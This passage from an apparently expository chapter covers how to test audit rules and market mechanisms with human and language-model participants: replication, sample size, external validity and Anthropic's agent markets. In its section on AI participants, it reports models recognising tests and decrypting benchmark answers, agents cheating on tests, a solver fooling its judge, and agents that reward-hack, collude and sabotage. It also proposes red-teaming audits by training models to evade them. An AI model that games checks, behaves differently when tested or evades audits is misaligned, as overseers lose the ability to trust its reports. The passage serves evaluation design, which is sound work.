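Finally, the sample size in the formula is the number of independent observations. If the 200 people play in 50 groups of four, there are only 50, and a correlation of 0.6 makes them as informative as 78 groups. The model would then have to predict each group's outcome from a description of its members, which is probably much harder than predicting one person's answer. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to their foreign-policy data and found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved the estimate from an unrepresentative human sample.

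### Mechanisms that no one has faced

The correction subtracts the model's measured error, so it requires data from people who have played under the mechanism in question. Using the error from a different mechanism can mislead badly. In the repair markets of the previous section, when there was no rule, human experts undertreated 73% of customers with big problems and GPT-5.1 with no stated goal undertreated 99.8%, an error of about 27 points. Under the rule that let customers see the treatment, GPT-5.1's figure was 100%. If a designer had subtracted the same 27 points, the corrected prediction would have been 73%, implying that the rule has no effect, but the actual human figure was 53%.

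More simulated data cannot show how much the model's behaviour differs from people's under the new rule. Manning and Horton point out that no statistical procedure can guarantee accurate predictions in arbitrary new settings without a correct causal model of behaviour, and nobody has one for people playing under a new mechanism.

They offer a partial solution: define a large family of games in advance and test people on a random sample of it. By varying the rules of their money-request game, they defined 883,320 games and drew 1,500, which 4,500 people then played. They had finalized their simulated players months earlier. On average, these players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the actions people chose as the unprompted model did, and 1.38 times as much as the game's equilibrium did. Because the games were drawn at random, the comparison holds on average across the whole family,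 including games nobody has played, within a known margin of error. It may not hold for any single game, and it covers only people's first attempt at a game.

A designer of audits could do the same on a smaller scale. The family might include every combination of ten fines, five detection rates, announced or secret audit rates, and two rules for who receives the fine, which makes 200 audit rules. The designer draws 30 at random, runs each with people, and records the difference between the model's predicted violation rate and the human rate. Suppose these errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The predicted difference between two untested rules could then easily be wrong by 20 points, so a predicted gap of 10 points is no basis for choosing between them, but a gap of 40 probably is. For a rule outside the family, such as one that adds a debate before the fine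 is imposed, the 30 sessions provide no estimate of the error, so the designer has to test the rule with people.

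## Choosing the sample and planning for replication

A test with people can also mislead, because the same experiment may give a different result when repeated. Replication projects measure how often this happens by repeating a set of published studies with new data and comparing the results. These projects help a designer decide how far to trust a single experiment on a mechanism and how large the next one should be.

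### How often results hold up

In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues tried to replicate one central finding from each of 18 laboratory studies in two leading economics journals. If a paper had several equally central findings, they preferred one about efficiency (*Predicting replicability*, 2021). They recruited enough participants to have at least a 90% chance of a significant result, known as statistical power, if the original effect was real and accurately measured. Eleven replications (61%) found a significant effect in the original direction, and the effects averaged 66% of their original size.

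The other seven findings weren't necessarily false. If all 18 effects were real but only 66% as large as published, the replications would have had about 60% power, and about eleven would have succeeded. But four replications found effects close to zero, which would rarely happen if every effect had shrunk by the same proportion.

A much larger project, SCORE, covered the social and behavioural sciences as a whole. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 (55%) replicated. The table counts each paper once and gives effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

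| Studies repeated | Share that replicated | Typical original effect | Typical replication effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 laboratory economics papers (Camerer and colleagues, means) | 61% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 164 social science papers (Tyner and colleagues, medians) | 49% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The 24 of these in economics and finance | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The lower rate for economics in the last row is weak evidence against laboratory experiments. SCORE included studies of existing data, and the samples are so small that the 61% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Tyner and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between disciplines. The success rate also ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 criteria defined success.

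The p-values in the original economics papers predicted replication better than expert opinion did. Seven of the eight findings with a p-value below 0.01 replicated, but only four of the other ten did. Before the replications, researchers familiar with experimental economics bet on the outcomes, and their market prices classified 11 of the 18 findings correctly. Predicting that every finding would replicate would also have been right 11 times.

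### Which market findings survived

Asset market experiments have replicated much less well. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, retested 17 results from four prominent studies, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Of the 14 results that were originally significant, only three replicated, and the effects averaged 2.9% of their original size.

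The earlier studies had linked price bubbles to traders' emotions, low self-control and the share of men in the market. None of these links replicated. FORRT's *Unleashing Animal Spirits*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the effects of emotion and self-control on mispricing were indistinguishable from zero.

The three results that replicated are apparently those about individual ability. According to FORRT's *What Makes a Good Trader?*, traders earned more if they scored well on cognitive reflection (checking an intuitive answer before accepting it), fluid intelligence or the ability to infer what others are thinking. The same study found no support for any of its six interactions between factors. Huber and colleagues also confirmed an older finding that experience reduces bubbles. Mispricing fell substantially when people traded in a second market, according to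 FORRT's *Thar She Blows*.

These replications support the conclusion that the effects of mood are not robust, but they don't show that the effects of rules are, since neither experience nor intelligence is a rule. There are still good reasons to expect the effects of rules to be more robust. A fine changes what every participant earns from a violation throughout the game, whereas a mood has to last until the decision and then change it. In a market, other traders can profit from the mistakes a mood causes. The effects of rules are also often large. When Fehr and Gächter let strangers punish free riders, contributions at least doubled in all three sessions.

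However, a large effect in one setting can be absent in another. In the punishment experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, the same kind of rule raised efficiency in some settings and lowered it in others. Claims about what markets can do are also less secure than they once seemed. In some early laboratory markets, each trader knew only part of what determined an asset's value, yet prices came to reflect everyone's combined knowledge. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* cites eight later studies that used variants of one such design and found substantial mispricing. A designer who wants to use a betting market to pool auditors' private knowledge should first test whether its prices reflect that combined knowledge.

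Camerer and colleagues suggest that experimental economics replicates fairly well because researchers pay participants according to their choices and do not deceive them. These practices probably help, but they don't guarantee that a finding will replicate.

### Planning for a smaller effect

Published effects tend to shrink in replications because journals favour significant results. Suppose a new audit rule lowers the violation rate by 5 percentage points, and a small experiment estimates this effect with a standard error of 5 points. The estimate is significant only if it exceeds 9.8 points. About 17% of such experiments would reach that level by luck, and their estimates would average 12.5 points, two and a half times the true effect. With a standard error of 1.5 points, more than 90% of experiments would find a significant effect, and these significant estimates would average about 5.3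 points.

The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. If the true effect is 66% of the published one, the experiment needs 1/0.66² = 2.3 times as many people. To detect a correlation *r* with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

*n* = 3 + (2.80/*z*)², where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)].

This gives 123 people for a correlation of 0.25 and 783 for a correlation of 0.10. If the true correlation is 0.10, an experiment with 123 people has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. With SCORE's medians for economics, the required sample rises from 98 to 462.

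A designer does better to plan the sample around the smallest effect that would justify using the mechanism than to guess how much a published effect will shrink. If an audit rule is worth using only when it prevents at least 5 violations per 100 rounds, the sample should be large enough to detect a reduction of that size, whatever an earlier study found. Missing a smaller effect would do no harm, because the rule would not be worth using anyway.

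Detecting an interaction takes a far larger sample than detecting a main effect. Suppose an experiment has four equal groups, with a small or large fine and a secret or announced audit rate. To estimate the effect of the fine, the experimenter compares everyone who faced the small fine with everyone who faced the large one. To find out whether announcing the audit rate changes that effect, the experimenter has to estimate it separately for the secret and announced rates and subtract one estimate from the other, which doubles the standard error. An interaction as large as the effect of the fine therefore takes four times as many participants to detect, and one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

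### Counting markets instead of traders

These sample sizes assume that participants are independent of one another. Traders in the same market see the same offers and prices, so their results tend to be alike. If the correlation between two traders in the same market is ρ, then *N* people in markets of *m* traders provide as much information about a rule as

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent people, provided that everyone in a market trades under the same rule. Ten markets with 22 traders each, as many as in Smith's first market, contain 220 people. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 220/7.3, or about 30. The table shows what the same 220 people are worth in other arrangements.

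| Arrangement | Worth in independent people |
|---|---|
| 5 markets of 44 | 16 |
| 10 markets of 22 | 30 |
| 20 markets of 11 | 55 |
| 55 markets of 4 | 116 |

Adding traders to the ten markets hardly helps. If the correlation between traders in the same market is 0.3, even an unlimited number of traders would provide only as much information as 10/0.3, or about 33, independent participants. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 between two measures would take 41 markets of 22 traders, and detecting one of 0.10 would take 260 such markets. Smaller markets would require fewer traders in total, but the correlation within markets may change with their size, and a mechanism meant for 22 traders may work differently with four.

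Prices and efficiency describe a whole market, so ten markets provide ten observations of them, however many people take part. If the rule has a large effect, the experimenter needs fewer markets to detect it. Suppose efficiency varies between markets with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For 80% power, the experimenter needs about 4 markets under each rule to detect a difference of 30 points, 9 to detect 20 points, and 142 to detect 5 points. The figure of 4 is slightly too low because the calculation ignores the extra uncertainty in very small samples.

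Experimenters can estimate the correlation and the variation between markets from pilot sessions. A handful of pilots gives only a rough estimate, so it is safer to calculate the sample size for a somewhat higher value as well.

### How much results depend on the design

Adding participants cannot correct for a design choice that applies to all of them. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much such choices matter by asking 45 research teams to each design an online experiment testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each experiment had a competitive condition and a control condition. About half of the teams measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity towards other participants. All the designs had to include monetary incentives and avoid deceiving participants. The organisers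 then randomly assigned 18,123 people from a single online pool to the experiments, about 400 to each.

On average, competition made behaviour less moral by 0.09 SD. In the teams' own analyses, eight designs showed a significant harmful effect at the 5% level, two showed a significant beneficial one, and 35 showed no significant effect. Chance alone can't explain these differences. The organisers analysed every design in the same way and estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about 30% of reasonable designs would have an effect opposite to the average. The teams' ratings of the quality of one another's designs did not predict the results.

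These figures show how best to use a given number of participants. With *N* people divided equally between two conditions and spread over *k* designs, the standard error of the average effect is

√(4/*N* + 0.17²/*k*).

| People | Designs | Standard error (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 18,000 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 18,000 | 45 | 0.03 |

For the general question, 400 people spread over ten designs are more informative than 18,000 people in one. This calculation treats the designs as a random draw from all reasonable ones and leaves out the work of building ten experiments. Still, an experimenter with money for a second round of sessions should probably spend it on a different version of the game, ideally one designed by another team. Someone who will deploy one specific audit rule doesn't need to know the average effect of all audit rules, but the experimenter still has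 to choose the payoffs, instructions and number of rounds for the laboratory version, and those choices could affect the result.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared this source of uncertainty with two others. They calculated *H*, the factor by which a study's standard error must be multiplied if its result is meant to apply beyond the particular population, design or analysis. The median *H* was 1.08 across populations, 3.36 across designs and 4.08 across analyses. Repeating an experiment at a second university may therefore reveal less than changing its design. However, the estimates for designs come from only two papers, and nearly all the studies were in psychology. *H* also rises with sample size, because larger samples reduce sampling error but not the other variation.

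Ignoring this variation makes significant results much less trustworthy than they appear. Suppose 30% of the hypotheses researchers test are true and their experiments have 90% power. If the design makes no difference, 89% of significant results reflect a true general hypothesis. If the real standard error is twice the reported one, only 49% do.

How the data are analysed can also change the result. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), independent teams reanalysed 110 recent articles, most of which were not based on experiments. When the teams made other reasonable choices with the same data, 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. The share fell to 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. Someone testing an audit rule could measure violations, harm or total earnings, and should choose the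 main measure before seeing any data.

### A thousand runs of one model

A thousand runs of one model with one prompt are easy to collect, and they precisely measure how that model responds to that prompt. But they provide almost no information about how other models would behave or how different wording would change the results. At a temperature of zero, the thousand runs may be almost identical.

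The formula for designs extends to this case. As a hypothetical example, suppose an audit rule's effect on the violation rate varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models, 5 between prompts and 8 between game designs. Half of the runs use the new rule and half the old one, with violation rates near 25%.

| Total runs | Models | Prompts | Designs | Standard error of the average effect |
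|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14.0 points |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 13.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5.7 points |

Running the same set-up a hundred times as often reduces the error by only 0.2 points, while spreading the original thousand runs over several models, prompts and designs reduces it by at least half. A report on the first row would give a standard error of only 2.7 points, because it would include only the variation between runs.

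The table somewhat overstates the benefit of adding models because its figures are calculated as if models were independent. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some developers train their models on the outputs of others. Ten models from three companies therefore provide less information than ten independent models would. The experimenter should choose models from different developers.

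A company that will deploy a single model can use its runs on that model, with several prompts and game designs, because it doesn't need to know the average over all models. It can repeat the main comparison when it changes to a new version. The number of copies in each game doesn't affect these calculations, because twenty-two copies trading in one market still provide only one observation of that market's efficiency.

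If the models stand in for people, the human data limit the precision of the comparison. Shao and colleagues calculate that a human experiment needs at least about 540 people per condition before a simulation can pass a test of agreement to within 0.10 SD, and about 136 for a margin of 0.20 SD. Adding simulated participants cannot lower these minimums, just as it cannot replace the human sample in prediction-powered inference.

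### Fixing the plan and publishing the materials

Preregistration means filing a dated plan for an experiment before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from presenting a result they stumbled on as the one they set out to test. Camerer and colleagues posted their plans publicly and sent them to the original researchers to check. For a test of an audit rule, the plan should specify the main outcome, the smallest effect worth detecting, the unit of analysis (a market or pair, not a single choice), the number of units and the rule for stopping data collection. It should also state what result would count as a successful replication, because the success rate depends so much on the criterion.

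Preregistration offers less protection with language models, because an experimenter can run the whole experiment privately in an afternoon before registering it. Suppose a rule has no effect and the experimenter tests it with 20 prompts. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The experimenter could then register that prompt, and if the effect is real for that one wording, the registered run might well find it again. In the preregistration, the team can commit to using prompts that someone outside the team will write after registration, or a model that the team has not yet used. The team should also publish a log of all pilot runs.

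Plans sometimes have to change, and readers can judge the changes only if they know about them. Shao and colleagues simulated two social-norm experiments and preregistered their main model and the targets it had to meet. Their paper identifies which checks they added after seeing the results, including the comparison with a prediction of zero.

The plan should also settle details that would seem trivial in an experiment with people. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies that put language models through economic experiments. Three set the temperature to 0, five set it to 1 and the rest made other choices. Most used both open answers and lists of options, while the others used only one of these formats. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, replacing open answers with a list of options significantly changed the models' choices in about half of the games.

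Studies also need a rule for handling invalid replies, since models sometimes refuse to take part or answer in the wrong format. Only four of the twelve studies reported how often models did so. If a model refuses mainly when the prompt asks it to consider a violation, discarding the refusals will make the model look less honest than it is. The report should give the number of invalid replies in each condition and show whether the conclusion changes when they are counted as compliance.

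A replication with language models also requires the same model, which may no longer be available because developers update the model behind a product name and withdraw older versions. Wang and colleagues therefore used dated versions, such as the GPT-4o release of 20 November 2024. Developers can withdraw dated versions too, so the experimenter can run at least part of the study on a model with published weights (the numbers set by training) and store a copy. If the main model is later withdrawn, other researchers can still reanalyse its saved replies and repeat the experiment on the stored model.

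Researchers should also publish the full prompts, the software that runs the game and every raw reply. Early experimental economists persuaded journals to print their instructions and sometimes their data, which Camerer and colleagues regard as one reason the field's results are relatively easy to check. Prompts are the equivalent of those instructions, and a summary is not enough because one added sentence can change how a model plays.

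Published files don't always work. The reanalysis of 110 articles covered journals that require data and code sharing, but the teams could reproduce only about 85% of the published results. For the rest, some of the code or data was missing, or the code failed or gave inconsistent results. The share of articles with replication files in these journals rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor, who checks the files before publication, much of the improvement came within the first year. A team testing a mechanism for its own company can get a similar check by asking a colleague who did not work on the experiment to rerun it from the files alone.

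## Judging whether a result will hold in deployment

A colleague can confirm a result by rerunning the experiment from its files, but the result may still not hold outside the laboratory. External validity is the extent to which it holds there, and Smith called the assumption that it does parallelism. He wrote in 1980 that propositions tested in the laboratory also apply elsewhere "where similar ceteris paribus conditions prevail", that is, where other things are similar. Under this assumption, if announced audits deter violations in the audit game, they should also deter them in a company whose agents have similar goals, information and options.

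Nobody can list everything that has to be similar for a result to hold in deployment. A theory leaves out most of the world and so implicitly assumes that the omitted features don't matter. Smith thinks only data from different environments can show whether this is true, so he wants field tests of any laboratory behaviour that replicates. Researchers can also start in the field. Charles Plott and Michael Levine first studied how an agenda affects a real group's majority decision, then ran laboratory versions to see whether the effect replicated.

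### The dispute over laboratory evidence

Smith took the idea of parallelism from the astronomer Harlow Shapley, who wrote that the same physical laws seem to hold everywhere. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, quote the same remark to contrast physics with human behaviour. A uranium atom decays the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but people may behave differently when watched. Levitt and List argue that laboratory behaviour depends on at least five things besides pay: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes.

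In their model, a person's utility from an action *a* is

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *W* is the effect on the person's wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The moral part depends on the stakes *v*, the strength *n* of any social norm against the action, and the scrutiny *s*. More scrutiny makes people behave better, so laboratory results will tend to exaggerate generosity and honesty.

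In the audit game, observation by an experimenter can make audits look more effective than they would be in deployment. At an announced audit rate of 0.25, a violation earns 0.8 on average. Suppose a participant who commits a violation feels guilt equivalent to losing 0.5 in private and 1.5 when an experimenter is recording it. This person complies in the laboratory but would commit violations at work. A control condition without audits doesn't expose the problem, because a violation then earns 4 and the person commits it even under observation. A designer comparing the two conditions would wrongly conclude that auditing a quarter of all reports would stop this person's violations at work.

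Levitt and List cite an experiment by List in which buyers offered a price and sellers then chose the quality of the good. In the laboratory, sellers rewarded higher offers with better quality. In a real market for sports cards, where sellers did not know anyone was recording their choices, this relationship largely disappeared.

Colin Camerer replied with direct comparisons of laboratory and field behaviour. In *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) summarise his argument that the five factors matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that there is no evidence against the external validity of experiments specifically designed to resemble a particular setting. Experimenters can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or add context. But ethics rules generally require that participants know they are being observed, so matching the setting in these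 ways doesn't remove the scrutiny that Levitt and List emphasise.

The evidence on the choice of participants favours Camerer. Kessler and Vesterlund cite a review of 13 studies in which students and professionals played the same standard games, and the professionals came closer than the students to economic theory in only one. On the wider question of whether laboratory results generalise, Al-Ubaydli and List reply to Camerer in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions must wait for more field experiments that connect laboratories to the settings of interest.

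Camerer also argues that experiments meant to find general principles don't have to predict behaviour in any particular setting, but experiments meant to inform policy do. An experiment used to choose an audit rule for deployed agents is of the second kind, so its results have to predict how agents will behave in that deployment.

### The direction of an effect and its size

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute is about the wrong question. Few experimenters expect the size of a laboratory effect to carry over, and Levitt and List themselves wrote that its direction probably will. In one fundraising experiment, donations rose nearly sixfold when the organisers announced they already had 67% of the target instead of 10%. Many people would expect a similar announcement to increase donations in other campaigns, though nobody expects a sixfold increase in all of them.

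Claims about the size of an effect and claims about its direction need different assumptions. Write the outcome as *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ), where *X*₁ is the mechanism and the other variables are everything else that affects *Y*. The size of the effect carries over only if the effect of *X*₁ does not depend on the other variables and *Y* changes with *X*₁ at a constant rate. The direction needs only that *Y* keeps rising (or keeps falling) with *X*₁ and that no change in the other variables reverses the relationship.

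Even the weaker assumption, that an effect keeps its direction when other variables change, can fail with language models. In Chupilkin's markets, changing the model reversed the ranking of the call market and the double auction. The direction of an effect is therefore established only for the models tested.

Many decisions also depend on the size of an effect, not just its direction. Suppose that auditing 40 of every 100 reports prevents 20 violations in the laboratory and 4 in deployment. If an audit costs 1 and a violation costs 5, auditing produces a net gain of 60 per 100 reports in the laboratory and a net loss of 20 in deployment, although it reduces violations in both.

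### What laboratory tests did for the spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio licences in 1994, after economists had tested possible auction designs in the laboratory. The experimenters expected the general principles from the laboratory to hold in the real auctions, but Kessler and Vesterlund note that the experiments were not meant to predict magnitudes, such as revenue.

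The main design problem was that a licence is often worth more to a company that also wins the neighbouring one. If licences are sold one at a time, the company has to bid on the first without knowing what the second will cost. The FCC chose a simultaneous auction, in which companies bid on many licences over repeated rounds and see all the prices as they rise. In the laboratory, simultaneous auctions generally allocated licences more efficiently than sequential ones, and allowing bids on packages could improve efficiency further when licences were worth more together. Trial runs also exposed faults in the bidding software.

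The tests did not prevent two later problems. In an auction in 1996 and 1997, some companies used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which licence to stay away from. In another auction, companies won licences with bids they could not pay, and some went bankrupt. An ordinary induced-value experiment would probably have missed both problems. Its bidders don't have to raise money and can't default. They also have only an hour or two to learn the rules, whereas telecommunications companies had months and could hire game theorists. Levitt and List also note that laboratory participants can't consult friends or experts.

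The FCC kept the simultaneous format but changed details, such as limiting bids to preset amounts. The laboratory experiments had therefore been useful for choosing between formats, but of little use for predicting actions that the laboratory version of the auction left out.

### What changes when the participants are AI systems

AI models change much faster from year to year than the companies in the spectrum auctions did. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not control a robot dog by itself and got stuck trying to connect to it. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 needed no human help and was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team on every task the teams had completed. A mechanism tested on Opus 4.1 would have faced an agent with very different abilities ten months later.

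An experimenter can check for this problem by running the main comparison on several successive versions of a model. If audits reduce violations by 20 percentage points with the oldest version, 14 with the middle one and 8 with the newest, the average of 14 is a poor forecast for the next version.

Deployed agents also have more ways to act than players in a game. A Claude model running a small shop in Anthropic's office had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money over time, partly because employees talked the model into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, far below cost. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom persuaded a shop agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A pricing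 game in which customers can only buy or decline would not have revealed this weakness.

Details of the task can matter just as much. A Harvard preprint reported that 94% of AI agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat or removed it. Mawer argues that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code itself. This was one engineer's informal test of one product, so it doesn't refute the preprint, but zero cases in 200 would be unlikely if the true rate in that set-up were above 1.5%. To find out which detail matters, an experimenter can start from the abstract game and add the deployment prompt, the tools and the longer task one at a time, noting where the effect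 changes.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which is similar to the scrutiny that worries Levitt and List. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers.

Test recognition distorts a comparison most when its rate differs between treatments. Suppose an audit rule has no effect, and a model commits a violation in half of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If the model recognises 20% of the runs without audits, it commits a violation in 0.8 × 50% = 40% of them. Announcing audits may make the test more obvious. If the model recognises 80% of the runs with audits, it commits a violation in only 0.2 × 50% = 10% of them, and the ineffective rule appears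 to prevent three-quarters of violations.

The experimenter should therefore estimate how often the model recognises the test in each condition, for instance by asking it after every run whether it was in a test. Asking may itself make the model suspicious, so the experimenter should also ask about some ordinary work, where the correct answer is no. The experimenter should give the model's decision real consequences rather than assure the model that a test is real. Real consequences become possible in the later stages of testing.

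The last difference is that developers keep training their models, and a mechanism that affects the training reward will shape the next version. For example, Kenton and colleagues' mathematics solver learned to get wrong answers past its judge. No one yet knows how quickly agents would adapt to an audit rule in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes current agents as susceptible to reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. Its experiments with groups of Claude agents also produced collusion and sabotage.

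A direct check is to train a copy of the model under the mechanism, with its payoff in the game as the reward. If that costs too much, the experimenter can give a model the full rules and many attempts, and instruct it to profit from violations without getting caught. In either case, the experimenter counts the violations committed and the violations caught, both before and after the training or repeated attempts. If the model commits more violations but fewer are caught, it has learned to evade the audits.

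### Two markets with real goods

Anthropic has run two markets that lie between a laboratory game and deployment. In the first, described in *Project Deal* (2026), language models acted as delegates for 69 employees, buying and selling personal belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should negotiate. Each person received a $100 budget, paid out at the end and adjusted for their trades. The delegates then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

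The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every delegate was Claude Opus 4.5. People actually carried out the deals from one of these two, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the other two copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Could chance explain it? |
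|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | No |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | No |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | No |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | Possibly |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | Possibly |

The price effects are large relative to the median sale price of $12. Yet people gave almost identical fairness ratings to deals made by Opus (4.05) and Haiku (4.06), where 4 means fair to both sides. An oversight mechanism that relied on complaints to identify bad delegates would have received few useful ones here.

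The evidence that people did not notice is weaker than the evidence that they lost money. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the same model, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. However, participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, while a customer in deployment would see only one, which makes a disadvantage harder to notice.

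Using real goods also meant that the researchers did not induce participants' values, as they could have in a laboratory. They knew the prices that people had stated in an interview, but could not calculate how much of the possible gain the market realised. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) partly solved this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the delegate's.

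The delegate's ranking of the ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But if traded books were like random pairs from the list, a delegate that swapped a book for one it ranked higher would leave its person worse off 39% of the time. According to Anthropic, the delegates traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. A better trading rule would have done little about that, but longer interviews might help more.

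Project Swap also fixed a weakness of Project Deal, in which participants chose their own bargaining instructions. People who told their delegates in Project Deal to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices, but those who asked for aggressive selling also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. In Project Swap, the researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The reruns make the comparison between models more precise for these people and these books, but they can't show how other people would fare.

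Both samples consisted of employees of the company that developed the models. They volunteered, presumably knew more about language models than most customers do, and traded with colleagues. One participant in Project Deal asked for a friendly delegate because it was important "to be thought of as nice". The researchers also say that they did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Staff at the same company had been ruthless towards the office shop, so the friendly behaviour probably came more from the situation than from the kind of people who work there. Before relying on such a market, a designer should test it with strangers who profit from exploiting the delegates.

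### From an abstract game to limited deployment

These markets suggest where in a series of tests to introduce real stakes. The table shows such a series for an audit rule. The cheapest and least harmful tests come first, and each test adds something the previous one left out.

| Step | What it adds | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Abstract game | Known payoffs and a condition without audits | Models fail the checks on their assigned goal, or the rule clearly prevents fewer violations than would justify its cost |
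| 2. Other models, prompts and versions of the game | Variation in what the first test held fixed | The effect reverses for the model meant for deployment, or shrinks with each new version |
| 3. Agents that try to beat the rule | Training or many attempts at evasion | Undetected violations rise above the tolerable level |
| 4. Realistic work with planted faults | Deployment prompt, tools and long tasks | The effect disappears, harm moves to actions the audit ignores, or the model recognises the test more often in one condition |
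| 5. Closed trial with real stakes | People with their own goals, including some who gain by exploiting the agents | Users do worse than without the mechanism, or suffer losses that neither they nor the overseer can detect |
| 6. Limited deployment | Ordinary users and work, with a cap on possible losses | Losses reach the cap, or audits catch clearly fewer planted faults than in step 4 |

The designer should set numerical values for these limits before each step begins, as in any preregistered plan. If a step fails, the designer can change the rule and return to the earliest step that the change might affect. A new fine, for example, requires a return to the abstract game, while a clearer notice to users may require repeating only the closed trial.

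In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify markets of AI agents partly by their permeability, or how freely the agents trade with the human economy. Project Deal excluded outsiders but allowed trade in real goods and money. A limited deployment can begin similarly, with few users, small budgets and reversible transactions, and become more permeable as results come in.

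Planted faults can also test audits in deployment. Suppose audits caught 80% of them in step 4. The overseer can warn the auditors, as in the laboratory, and add 100 similar faults to the reports they will check. If the catch rate were still 80%, the auditors would catch fewer than 72 only about 2% of the time, so a result that low should halt the expansion. The planted faults must not reach customers, and they must resemble the faults that agents produce. Otherwise the auditors may become good at finding only the planted kind.

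Limited deployment also needs a comparison group. The designer can randomly assign the audit rule to half of the participating teams and count teams, not reports, as the independent observations. If every team adopts the rule on the day the developer releases a new model, nobody can tell which of the two changed the violation rate. Whenever the model changes, the designer should keep the old version in place until they have the results of repeating steps 2 to 4 with the new one.
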